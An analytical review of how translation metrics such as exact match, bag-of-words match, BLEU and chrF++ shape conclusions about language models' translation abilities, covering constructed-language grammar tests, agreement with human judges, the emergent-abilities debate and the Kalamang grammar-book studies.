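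Bag-of-words match is enough to show the difference between these two models, but it also falls to zero when nearly every output contains a wrong word. With 837 rules, both models score 0 on exact match and bag-of-words match, while chrF++ is 22.7 for Gemma-3-12b and 9.9 for Gemma-3-4b. In this case, only scores that give partial credit show that the larger model still gets something right.

### Do lenient scores agree with human judges?

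Lenient scores can agree closely with human judgement when researchers compare whole sets of translations. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen had the linguist judge Qwen3.8-27B's translations into English under three conditions: without help, with dictionary entries and word analyses in the prompt, and with software tools the model could call. The table shows how many of the 68 translations the linguist accepted, with the chrF++ score in brackets.

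| Help for the model | Komi-Zyrian | Moksha | Erzya | Udmurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (29.9) | 1 (22.4) | 0 (20.2) | 4 (24.5) |
| Analyses in the prompt | 17 (37.8) | 11 (30.2) | 11 (29.7) | 4 (26.2) |
| Tools | 23 (40.5) | 11 (31.6) | 11 (30.9) | 10 (29.7) |

Across these 12 cells, the number of accepted translations has a linear correlation of 0.98 with chrF++ and 0.95 with BLEU. The rank correlations are lower, at 0.90 for chrF++ and 0.79 for BLEU.

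Each additional chrF++ point goes with about 1.1 more accepted translations. The best-fitting line reaches zero acceptances at a chrF++ of about 21, well above the floor of 11.5 for unrelated sentences (own calculations). The relationship may differ with another model or text, since all 12 cells use the same 68 sentences, model and linguist.

Small differences in chrF++ are less reliable even here. Three cells have chrF++ scores between 29.7 and 29.9, but their acceptances range from 8 to 11, and the cell with the highest score has the fewest acceptances.

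The correlation does not apply to single sentences, as Chelombitko and Hämäläinen point out. One reference is "Father began to laugh." For the Udmurt version, the model wrote "Father began to mock:", which the linguist rejected but which has a chrF++ score of 61.8. An invented alternative, "Dad burst out laughing.", describes the right event but scores only 19.6 (own calculations).

Errors of this kind partly cancel out over many sentences. Dreyer and Marcu compared BLEU with scores based on how much a human annotator had to edit each output to correct it. For Arabic, the correlation was 0.51 for single sentences, 0.82 for blocks of 16 sentences and 0.96 for blocks of 64. Adding references helped most with single sentences, where four references raised the correlation to 0.68. A lenient score is therefore much better at comparing systems than at deciding whether a single translation is acceptable.

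Larger studies confirm that overlap scores carry real information but also make many mistakes. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, regularly compares automatic scores with human ratings. One simple measure of agreement, from a 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues, is how often a score ranks two systems in the same order as human judges do. Petty and colleagues cite the same study for the warning that overlap scores can overstate translation quality.

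WMT used this measure from 2021 to 2023. In the 2025 results, chrF (chrF++ without word matching) agrees with the judges on 78.3% of system pairs and BLEU on 76.7%. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, mainly use a refined version that also accounts for how certain each difference is. For single passages, they measure how often a score and the judges agree on the order of two translations of the same source, including ties. The table shows both measures for the 14 language pairs with references.

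| Score | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge, without the reference | 84.9 | 48.9 |
| chrF | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| BLEU | 77.0 | 54.3 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 70.9 | 53.9 |
| A trained score that sees only the output | 57.2 | 49.4 |

On single passages, chrF ranked near the top of the automatic scores, which surprised Lavie and colleagues. They could not fully explain it, but noted that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered a wider range of languages. The selection of passages may also have helped chrF, because the human judges rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' outputs differed most, and the organisers used chrF to measure those differences (own inference).

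However, chrF's lead on single passages is small in absolute terms. It agrees with the judges 6 points more often than a score that uses neither the source nor the reference. When comparing systems, its lead over that score is nearly 22 points.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes results from WMT's 2026 evaluation that show a similar contrast. Over eight translation directions, chrF reaches 89.0 on system comparisons and a correlation of 0.60 on differences between individual translations. WMT changed its measure for individual translations between 2025 and 2026, so the 0.60 does not show an improvement over the 55.4 in 2025.

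Automatic scores can agree much less with human judgments when the translation is literary. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models on *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel full of cultural references, and found almost no correlation between BLEU's ranking of the models and the human ranking. On individual samples, every automatic score tested correlated extremely weakly with human ratings. This may be partly because, as Dreyer and Marcu's results suggest, good translations can differ so much in wording that overlap with one of them reveals little about quality.

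Studies of little-documented languages usually have fewer human judgements to compare the scores with. Adjovi and colleagues had three evaluators per language rate 50 translations from each of three systems. For Fongbe, the overlap scores gave the same ranking as the evaluators. For Hausa, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o Mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on every automatic metric. With only three systems, a random ranking would match the evaluators' one time in six (own calculation), so the agreement for Fongbe is weak evidence that the scores track human judgement.

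Researchers may still have to use overlap scores for these languages, because the alternatives depend on training data. COMET needs a model that has already learned the target language, and Chelombitko and Hämäläinen found none for their four Uralic languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) relies only on chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because WMT's organisers doubted that their usual scores were reliable for those languages. A language invented for a test has no model that has learned it, but its grammar can provide a complete list of the correct answers, which Bhojpuri and Maasai lack.

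## How does the choice of score change conclusions about what a model can do?

Petty and colleagues base their conclusions on exact match and give the other three scores in an appendix. Those scores lead to different conclusions for two of their findings, about word order and sentence length. All-or-nothing scoring is also central to a wider dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

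### Does the target word order matter?

Petty and colleagues conclude that the target language's word order has a negligible effect and that models can reorder words by following the rules. The table shows two of their models, each translating from a subject–verb–object (SVO) source.

| Model and grammar size | Target order | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
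| GPT-5, 8,026 rules | SVO | 24.6 | 24.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
| | SOV | 21.2 | 22.5 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| | OVS | 20.8 | 21.7 | 55.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5-nano, 46 rules | SVO | 89.2 | 89.6 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| | SOV | 12.1 | 80.4 | 50.4 | 84.0 |
| | OVS | 8.3 | 79.6 | 37.1 | 76.1 |

Exact match and bag-of-words match together show that GPT-5-nano can look up words but usually can't rearrange them. It finds the right words in about 80% of sentences for both SOV and OVS, 9 or 10 points less than for SVO, where the order stays the same. But of the outputs with the right words, 15% have them in the right order for SOV and 10% for OVS, compared with nearly all for SVO (own calculations). Exact match alone would suggest that the model can hardly use the grammar, and bag-of-words match alone that word order makes little difference.

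The model does sometimes get the word order right in short sentences. In the shortest group, averaged over all grammar sizes, about half of its SOV outputs with the right words are also in the right order. In the next group, centred on 10.5 words, only 7% are (own calculations). Longer sentences in these grammars can contain clauses within clauses, each of which needs reordering.

With 8,026 rules, about three quarters or more of GPT-5's outputs contain at least one wrong, missing or extra word. Exact match rejects these outputs whatever their word order, so it can't show whether the order is also wrong, which BLEU partly can. GPT-5 fails exact match about equally often with each order, but its BLEU falls by 15.7 points between SVO and OVS, so its failures are further from the reference when the order changes. If the printed scores are averages over sentences, the outputs that fail exact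 match have an average BLEU of 62 for SVO, 53 for SOV and 44 for OVS (own calculations).

The BLEU gap between SVO and OVS comes from long sentences. Averaged over grammar sizes, GPT-5's BLEU for the shortest sentences is 92.2 with SVO and 92.3 with OVS. For the longest, BLEU is 87.1 with SVO and 77.5 with OVS, while exact match is almost the same (53.8 and 54.1).

Scrambled word order is a plausible reason for the difference in BLEU, especially as chrF++, which is less sensitive to order, is equal for SOV and OVS. But BLEU also depends on where in a sentence the wrong words fall, and a new word order changes their positions. Petty and colleagues do not report bag-of-words overlap, which would help to separate the two explanations. If it stayed level across the three orders while BLEU fell, the model would be finding as many of the right words but arranging them worse.

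Another difficulty is that grammars of the same size and type can differ in difficulty. The size and script tests each include a condition that should match one in the word-order test:

| Target order, about 8,030 rules | Test | GPT-5 exact match | GPT-5 BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | Word order | 24.6 | 71.4 |
| SVO | Script | 20.8 | 71.8 |
| SOV | Word order | 21.2 | 62.7 |
| SOV | Size | 48.7 | 78.0 |

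The two SVO results differ by 3.8 points on exact match, the same as the gap between SVO and OVS in the word-order test. The two SOV results differ by 27.5 points, so something other than grammar size and word order must affect the score. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a single grammar size, including the conclusion that BLEU scores show an effect. However, BLEU is highest for SVO and lowest for OVS at each of the four largest grammar sizes, while exact match does not rank the three orders consistently.

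GPT-5-mini falls between the other two models. With 46 rules, it scores at least 96 on exact match for every order. With 826 rules, its exact match falls from 70.0 for SVO to 55.0 for SOV, although its bag-of-words match rises slightly, from 70.0 to 73.3. With 4,026 rules, exact match differs by only a few points across the three orders (7.1, 5.8 and 3.7) because it has little room to fall, but BLEU falls from 56.6 to 29.6 and 23.5.

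The claim that word order does not matter holds across grammar sizes only for GPT-5, and only on exact match. GPT-5 is also the only model in the main chart of the word-order results. Petty and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is applying many rules, not reordering. That fits GPT-5, but GPT-5-nano and Gemma-3-12b already fail at reordering when the grammar has 46 rules.

### Are longer sentences harder?

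Petty and colleagues also report that performance drops as sentences get longer. When GPT-5 translates out of a language with verb agreement into one without it, exact match falls by almost 40 points between the shortest and longest sentences, while BLEU rises by almost 5.

| Middle of the length group | Exact match | BLEU | Average BLEU of outputs that fail exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 words | 57.3 | 77.7 | 48 |
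| 10.5 words | 44.2 | 83.0 | 70 |
| 15 words | 36.3 | 83.8 | 75 |
| 19.5 words | 26.7 | 84.8 | 79 |
| 33 words | 17.7 | 82.5 | 79 |

I calculated the last column, again treating the printed scores as averages over sentences. It shows how both trends can be true. Longer translations fail more often, but a typical failure affects a smaller part of the sentence.

A five-word output with one wrong word has an average BLEU of 50 across the five possible positions of the error. A 33-word output scores about 84 with two wrong words and 75 with three, if the errors are well apart and away from the ends (own calculations, with exponential smoothing). The failed outputs in the shortest group therefore seem to have one wrong word in five, and those in the longest group two or three in 33. Given these estimates and the failure rates, about 9% of words are wrong overall in short sentences and 6% in long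 ones.

Some of these errors may not be the model's, since the agreement test's scoring may reject valid translations, but the effect on the scores is the same either way. One error per clause, for example at the verb, would produce this pattern if longer sentences have more words per clause.

Whether longer sentences are "harder" depends on what the translation is for. Someone who needs entirely correct sentences should expect far fewer of them among the long ones, but someone correcting the output by hand would make slightly fewer corrections per hundred words in long sentences than in short ones.

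Exact match and BLEU sometimes fall together. In the size test, GPT-5's exact match falls from 95.0 for the shortest sentences to 73.4 for the longest, and its BLEU falls from 97.7 to 89.4. The failed long outputs have an average BLEU of 60, which corresponds to about five scattered wrong words in a 36-word sentence (own calculations). In that test, long sentences fail more often and the failures are more serious.

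The reversal also depends on the model. In the same agreement condition, GPT-5-nano's exact match falls from 53.3 to 9.2 and its BLEU from 75.3 to 65.2. GPT-5-nano therefore translates longer sentences less well even when errors count in proportion to length.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The effect of sentence length on exact match has a counterpart in research on how models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. Wei and colleagues argue that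 nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that new risks could appear in the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the score. They assume that a model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. If a model has *N* parameters, its chance of getting one token right is then

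*p* = *e*^(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so *p* approaches 1 as *N* increases. If an answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is *p*^*L*.

Suppose a series of models halves the share of wrong words at each step. The scores would be as follows (own calculations):

| Step | Words right | Exact match, 3 words | Exact match, 20 words | BLEU |
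|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 22 | 0.004 | 28 |
| 2 | 80 | 51 | 1 | 57 |
| 3 | 90 | 73 | 12 | 77 |
| 4 | 95 | 86 | 36 | 88 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 93 | 60 | 94 |
| 6 | 98.8 | 96 | 78 | 97 |

The share of correct words rises most at the beginning and then levels off. Exact match for 20-word sentences is almost flat at first, when the model learns the most words, then climbs by 24 points at each of steps 4 and 5. A researcher who saw only this column might think that the model had suddenly learned to translate at step 3 or 4. With three-word sentences, the same models would seem to improve from the start.

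Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small test sets, on which a model with a low success rate can easily score zero. When they generated more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family, even the smaller models performed above chance on exact accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred scores showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent by hand appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which takes every option's probability into account. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

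### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can make gradual improvement on long answers look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because they also found jumps in classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can add up. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss of small LaMDA models improved with size while exact match, BLEU or accuracy stayed near random. This supports part of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, but it also shows that partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. BLEU gives partial credit, but it doesn't change when a correct word becomes more probable without yet appearing in the output.

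The most direct reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues. They tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they used the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is

Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)²

where the sum runs over the options, *ŷ* is the probability the model gives to an option, and *y* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With four options, equal probabilities give 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

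All three scores began to improve only when the loss on the training text fell below a threshold. Du and colleagues concluded that continuous scores can't remove this threshold. They therefore proposed defining emergence by training loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

The Brier score removed the jumps in one study but not in the other, and the two studies used different models and tasks. Their results are compatible if only some jumps come from the score, which is the position taken in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models. The review cites four studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples or in a model's internal representations during a single training run. According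 to the review, it is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

Averaging can make gradual progress look abrupt or hide abrupt changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how mixing easy and hard items can create an apparent threshold when progress within each group is smoother. It recommends checking a supposed jump with a continuous score, at separate levels of difficulty and with different prompts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that training runs with different random starting points can fall into two groups. If some runs have acquired an ability and others have not, the average can rise gradually even though each run changes abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in the vocabulary of a model's output that do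 not appear in the usual loss curve.

Researchers also disagree about which score is right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a score should be judged on whether it represents mastery of the task, as well as on whether it is mathematically continuous. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. Partial credit is easier to justify for translation, because a reader can often use a sentence with one wrong word. But it is hard to justify when the wrong word is "not" or when a change in word order swaps the subject and the object.

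### A jump that moves with the score

Petty and colleagues' results show that the choice of score can change both the size of a jump and where it occurs. The table compares all six models on SVO-to-SOV translation with 46 rules.

| Model | Exact match | Bag-of-words match | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 74.0 |
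| GPT-5-nano | 12.1 | 80.4 | 50.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

On exact match, the ability to translate seems to appear between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, where the score rises by 87 points. On chrF++, by far the largest rise is between the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Bag-of-words match rises in two steps of about 40 points. The scores rise at different points because Gemma-3-12b can find many of the words, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 reliably put them in order.

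The chrF++ score also jumps sharply, from 11.5 to 74.0, even though it gives partial credit. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because three sizes of Gemma are too few to show the shape of the curve. A model with 8 billion parameters might score 40. The smaller models may also have failed to follow the long instructions, in which case the jump would partly reflect instruction following rather than translation. Since the six models come from two families, the table as a whole provides little evidence about the effect of size.

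### Learning curves for constructed languages

Jeong and colleagues provide a curve with many more points. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on translated sentence pairs, separately for eight constructed languages with more than 20,000 pairs each, and measured chrF++ at intervals. The model learned from training instead of from a description in the prompt, and the horizontal axis is the amount of training instead of model size. But the curve allows a similar test of whether a jump can appear without an all-or-nothing score.

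Only two of the eight languages used for translation from English, Quenya and Klingon, have invented vocabularies. The other six derive theirs from natural languages.

| Training tokens | Quenya | Klingon | Average, invented | Average, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 33.0 |
| 2,048 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 39.0 |
| 32,768 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 41.7 |
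| 65,536 | 28.3 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 45.3 |
| 131,072 | 41.5 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 47.6 |
| 262,144 | 50.7 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 51.2 |
| 524,288 | 60.8 | 47.7 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 57.2 |

Jeong and colleagues say that scores for languages with invented vocabularies stay low for the first 16,000 tokens and then rise sharply. By 16,000 tokens, these languages had made only 3% of their eventual gain, compared with 25% for languages with derived vocabularies (own calculations). The difference remained when Jeong and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain still possible, so it doesn't arise only because the invented languages had more room to improve. Kotava, another language with an invented vocabulary, followed a similar curve, and the same contrast appeared in three other models.

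Exact match can't explain this pattern, since Jeong and colleagues did not use it. Much of the apparent suddenness comes from the graph's horizontal axis, where each step doubles the number of tokens. The flat part covers four of the ten doublings between the first and last checkpoints, but less than 2% of the training. The average for invented vocabularies rises by 0.27 points per thousand tokens between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, but by only 0.016 in the final doubling (own calculations). On a linear axis, the curve would rise steeply almost from the beginning and then level off.

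Even on an axis where each step doubles the number of tokens, the score does not rise in one leap. From 16,384 tokens onwards, each doubling adds between 4.5 and 11.4 points. Reaching a score of about 20 also takes two to four times as much training for Klingon as for Quenya.

The model may still have been learning during the flat part. Scores of 6 to 10 are no better than those unrelated text or a copy of the English sentence would typically get, so chrF++ can't measure small improvements in that range. The score can even fall by a few points as the model learns, for example when it stops copying English and starts producing wrong Klingon words. Jeong and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of words in the eight languages with those of their English meanings. Matching pairs became more similar, relative to mismatched ones, as training went on. Closely comparing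 that measure with chrF++ over the first 16,000 tokens would help show whether the model was improving in ways that chrF++ didn't measure.

One of their examples, from Toki Pona, shows that a partial-credit score can fail to reflect progress. The reference translation of "My hovercraft is full of eels" describes rope fish being in a water-moving house. I calculated the overlap without the reference's optional word for "many".

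| Training tokens | Meaning of the output | Bag-of-words overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I fix "eels". | 25.0 |
| 4,096 | I want an emotional house. | 37.5 |
| 16,384 | A day is in water of water of water. | 37.5 |
| 65,536 | My house has many "eel"s. | 37.5 |
| 262,144 | My water-moving house has a rope fish. | 87.5 |

The overlap is the same for three outputs, although the third is much closer in meaning than the other two, and then more than doubles for the next output. Exact match would be 0 for every output, including the final one, which conveys most of the meaning in different words.

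Exact match would also have made the model's progress in Quenya and Klingon seem to start later. If we assume for a rough estimate that errors are independent, a five-word sentence would be entirely correct about 2% of the time after 131,072 tokens, 5% after 262,144, 11% after 524,288 and 19% at the end of training. For 20-word sentences, the final figure would be about 0.1% (own calculations). A researcher who used exact match on sentences of that length would probably have concluded that the model had learned nothing from a million tokens of training.

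## Did the choice of score shape the dispute over learning a language from a grammar book?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model given a grammar book applies the book's explanations or just picks up words and example translations. Most studies of this question use chrF or chrF++, on which a translation with the right words but faulty grammar can score well. The clearest successes with explanations come from Marmonier and colleagues and from Petty and colleagues, who required exact or nearly exact answers. But both groups also used artificial languages and different models, so the score may not be the main reason for the disagreement.

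### The first claims about Kalamang

Tanzer and colleagues started the discussion in 2023 with *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The language, Kalamang, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web, so models have to rely on the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts, lists the benchmark's materials as the grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. For English to Kalamang, Tanzer and colleagues reported a chrF of 45.8, against 57.0 for a linguist on the same task. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire book and reported 59.1. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and describes the Gemini result as better than human.

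Google claimed that the model had reached a similar level to a person learning from the same book. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, a sceptic on X asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. Google's report did include human ratings, but they came from the person who had provided the human baseline. Aycock and colleagues point out that this person was not fluent in Kalamang and was also rating their own translations.

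The model's lead over the linguist is only 2.1 points, on a test of 50 short sentences. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4.1, they estimated a standard deviation of about 3 points for scores in this range. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model or the linguist translated better. Petty and colleagues say that the models in both studies fell short of the human. That conflicts with the chrF figures for English to Kalamang, unless they meant the opposite direction or the ratings.

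A high score for the whole book also doesn't show which part of it helped.

### Explanations or examples?

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated examples. They merged the benchmark's two test sets into a single set of 100 sentences and scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations with chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
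| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples, as extracted from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples as plain sentence pairs | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Examples with a gloss for each word | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues concluded that almost all the improvement comes from the examples. They estimated that adding explanations raises the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowers it by 0.3 points for translation into English. But the gain into Kalamang depends on the format of the examples. The whole book scores 0.7 points more than the glossed examples, 3.6 more than the extracted ones and 7.8 more than the plain pairs (own calculations).

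Glossed examples matter because they put some of the grammar into the prompt in condensed form. In the Kalamang sentence about the dog and the fish, for instance, the gloss for *sor=at* is "fish" plus a label that marks it as the object.

The explanations alone raise the score by 11.6 points for translation into Kalamang and 14.8 for translation into English, compared with no material. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to the words in the explanations. They found that the share of the test's vocabulary in a prompt predicts the prompt's chrF++ score well, and that the explanations add nothing significant beyond this. However, chrF++ depends mostly on finding the right words, so a small benefit from better grammar would be hard to detect this way.

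They had switched from chrF to chrF++ to take word order into account, but the change makes little difference. The earlier seven-word example, with its verb in the wrong place, scores 88.7 on chrF and 87.4 on chrF++ (own calculations). Learning where the verb goes could therefore add at most 11 to 13 points, even though the translation is ungrammatical without it.

Aycock and colleagues also tested grammar more directly, and these results are harder to attribute to the choice of score. In one test, Gemini had to label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and grammatical functions. It labelled 45.4% correctly with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations. In another, it had to pick the original sentence over one with its words rearranged, and it again did at least as well with the examples as with the whole book. It did best on both tests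 with the examples plus a standardised list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. This suggests the model could use grammatical information in a convenient form but made poor use of the book's explanations.

Results were similar for other languages. For Guarani, translations made with the whole book scored 3.6 points lower than those made with only its examples when translating from English, and 3.1 points lower in the other direction. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. According to Shaw and colleagues, the model did better in all but three cases with a dictionary and example sentences than when it also had the full grammar book.

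*Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language descriptions, calls the results of Hus and Anastasopoulos for translation into English "almost usable", with chrF++ between 25 and 55. That range is too wide for one description of quality. In the Uralic study discussed earlier, the linguist accepted 4 of 68 translations when chrF++ was 24.5 and 23 when it was 40.5.

### Rules that decide the answer

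Marmonier and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion when they tested GPT-4o-mini on their enciphered French and Latin. They prompted the model with either full grammar excerpts or only the examples from those excerpts, and the difference in scores is the effect of the explanations. The table shows the average share of correct answers when the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Material in the prompt | English to cipher | Cipher to English |
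|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 0 | 2.4 |
| Dictionary entries and examples | 1.8 | 22.8 |
| Dictionary entries and full excerpts | 9.5 | 32.4 |

The zero in the first row is expected. The dictionary entries in the printed example cover "horse" and "large" but not "the" or the plural endings, so the model could not have known the correct phrase.

The explanations helped most with simple rules. When translating from English, the full excerpts raised the share of correct answers from 15% to 66% for plural nouns, but only from 0% to 3% for phrases with a feminine adjective. For the most complex French sentences, the share stayed at 0%. Training the model on worked examples raised the overall average to 62.9%, but accuracy on the Latin ciphers, which were not included in the training, stayed at 3% or below.

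These results would look less impressive on chrF++. In one cipher, the correct translation of "the horses" is *cgçà jeugzorvàt*. A model that ignores the irregular plural would write *cgçà jeugzorcçà*, which is wrong but scores 62.1 on chrF++. For "the large horses", the same mistake scores 78.5 (own calculations).

If every wrong answer were a near miss of this kind, the 51-point gain for plural nouns would shrink to 19 points on chrF++, which is still easy to see. The average gain across all sentence types would shrink from 7.7 points to between 1.7 and 2.9 (own calculations). In a test as small as the one for Kalamang, a researcher could easily mistake that for chance. The real wrong answers were probably more varied, and chrF++ scores might also have risen for sentences that improved but were still wrong.

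### What speakers thought

Shaw and colleagues asked speakers of Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people in and around Nigeria, to assess translations from English. GPT-4.1 translated the sentences using a dictionary and either a complete grammar book or only its 2,001 example sentences. A linguist who did not know Kanuri also translated some of the sentences using the dictionary and the book.

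For fluency, speakers who had not seen the English chose between one of these translations and one by a native speaker. For accuracy, Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and a native English speaker chose the back-translation closer in meaning to the original. Shaw and colleagues doubled the resulting percentages, so a score of 100 means the evaluators could not tell the two apart.

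| Test and translator | chrF | chrF++ | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| General: GPT-4.1, examples | 19.2 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 28.8 |
| General: linguist, whole grammar | 19.3 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| Humanitarian: GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 23.4 | 18.4 | 6.9 | 35.3 |
| Humanitarian: GPT-4.1, examples | 24.3 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 35.3 |

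Neither the scores nor the evaluators favoured the whole grammar, but the human evidence is limited. By my reconstruction, the accuracy figures on the general test are consistent with 10 wins out of 102 against a native translation for the whole grammar and 14 for the examples. On the humanitarian test, they are consistent with 17 wins out of 100 for both. Translating back also introduced new errors. The "toad" in one sentence became a frog in one version and a salamander in the other.

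The evaluators' results also show that a single score can hide a weakness. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 5.1 points higher on chrF for humanitarian sentences than for general ones, but its humanitarian translations were less fluent, though more accurate.

In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. They added resources to GPT-4o's prompt one at a time and scored 337 translations into English. Besides BLEU and chrF, they used SBERT, which estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning.

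| Material in the prompt | BLEU | chrF | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Dictionary | 7.6 | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| Dictionary and similar examples | 8.8 | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| The same, plus a short grammar | 8.3 | 33.1 | 60.7 |
| The same, plus a longer grammar | 8.5 | 33.8 | 61.2 |
| The same, plus the longer grammar's own examples | 8.9 | 33.8 | 60.4 |

With the longer grammar and its examples, BLEU and chrF rise by less than 0.1 and SBERT falls by 1.0, so whether the grammar helped depends on the score. Pei and colleagues reasonably conclude that grammars hardly help, but the model already had some grammatical information before it was given the excerpts. A program had divided the words into stems and suffixes, and the dictionary explained each suffix. One entry says that *-mbi* marks a present or future verb form. These explanations alone had raised chrF by 1.1 points.

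Three experts in Manchu rated 33 of the sentences on a scale of 0 to 100. The average rose from 29.0 without help to 64.5 with the dictionary and examples, which confirms that the prompt made a large difference. The better version's BLEU on the full test was only 8.8, so a low BLEU is a poor guide to how much of the meaning a translation keeps. But the experts did not rate any translations made with the grammar excerpts, so their ratings can't show whether explanations help.

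### Kalamang results since then

More recent Kalamang results are consistent with those of Aycock and colleagues. Meta's *Llama 4* page gives scores for two models with half of the book and with all of it, and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page identifies the score as chrF. When translating from English into Kalamang, Llama 4 Maverick scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, while the smaller Scout scored 42.2 and 39.7. Into English, neither model's score changed by more than 0.3 points. Providing more of the book therefore did not help, though these figures do not separate the effect of its explanations from that of its examples.

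In June 2026, Šnajdr and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to use language descriptions by rewarding it for translations with high chrF scores. The training used languages other than Kalamang. They then repeated the training and testing with one part of the prompt removed each time.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang, chrF | Kalamang to English, chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, examples and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
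| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without examples | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar again contributes least, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose the passages. They picked the two passages from the book that shared the most text with the source sentence, but a passage that repeats a sentence's words may not explain its structure. The reward may also have mattered, since training on chrF gives a model less incentive to learn a rule that affects one ending than to find another word in the dictionary.

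The model has only 4 billion parameters, so its scores don't show what the strongest current models could do with the book. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Llama 4 Maverick surpassed the 59.1 that Google reported in 2024.

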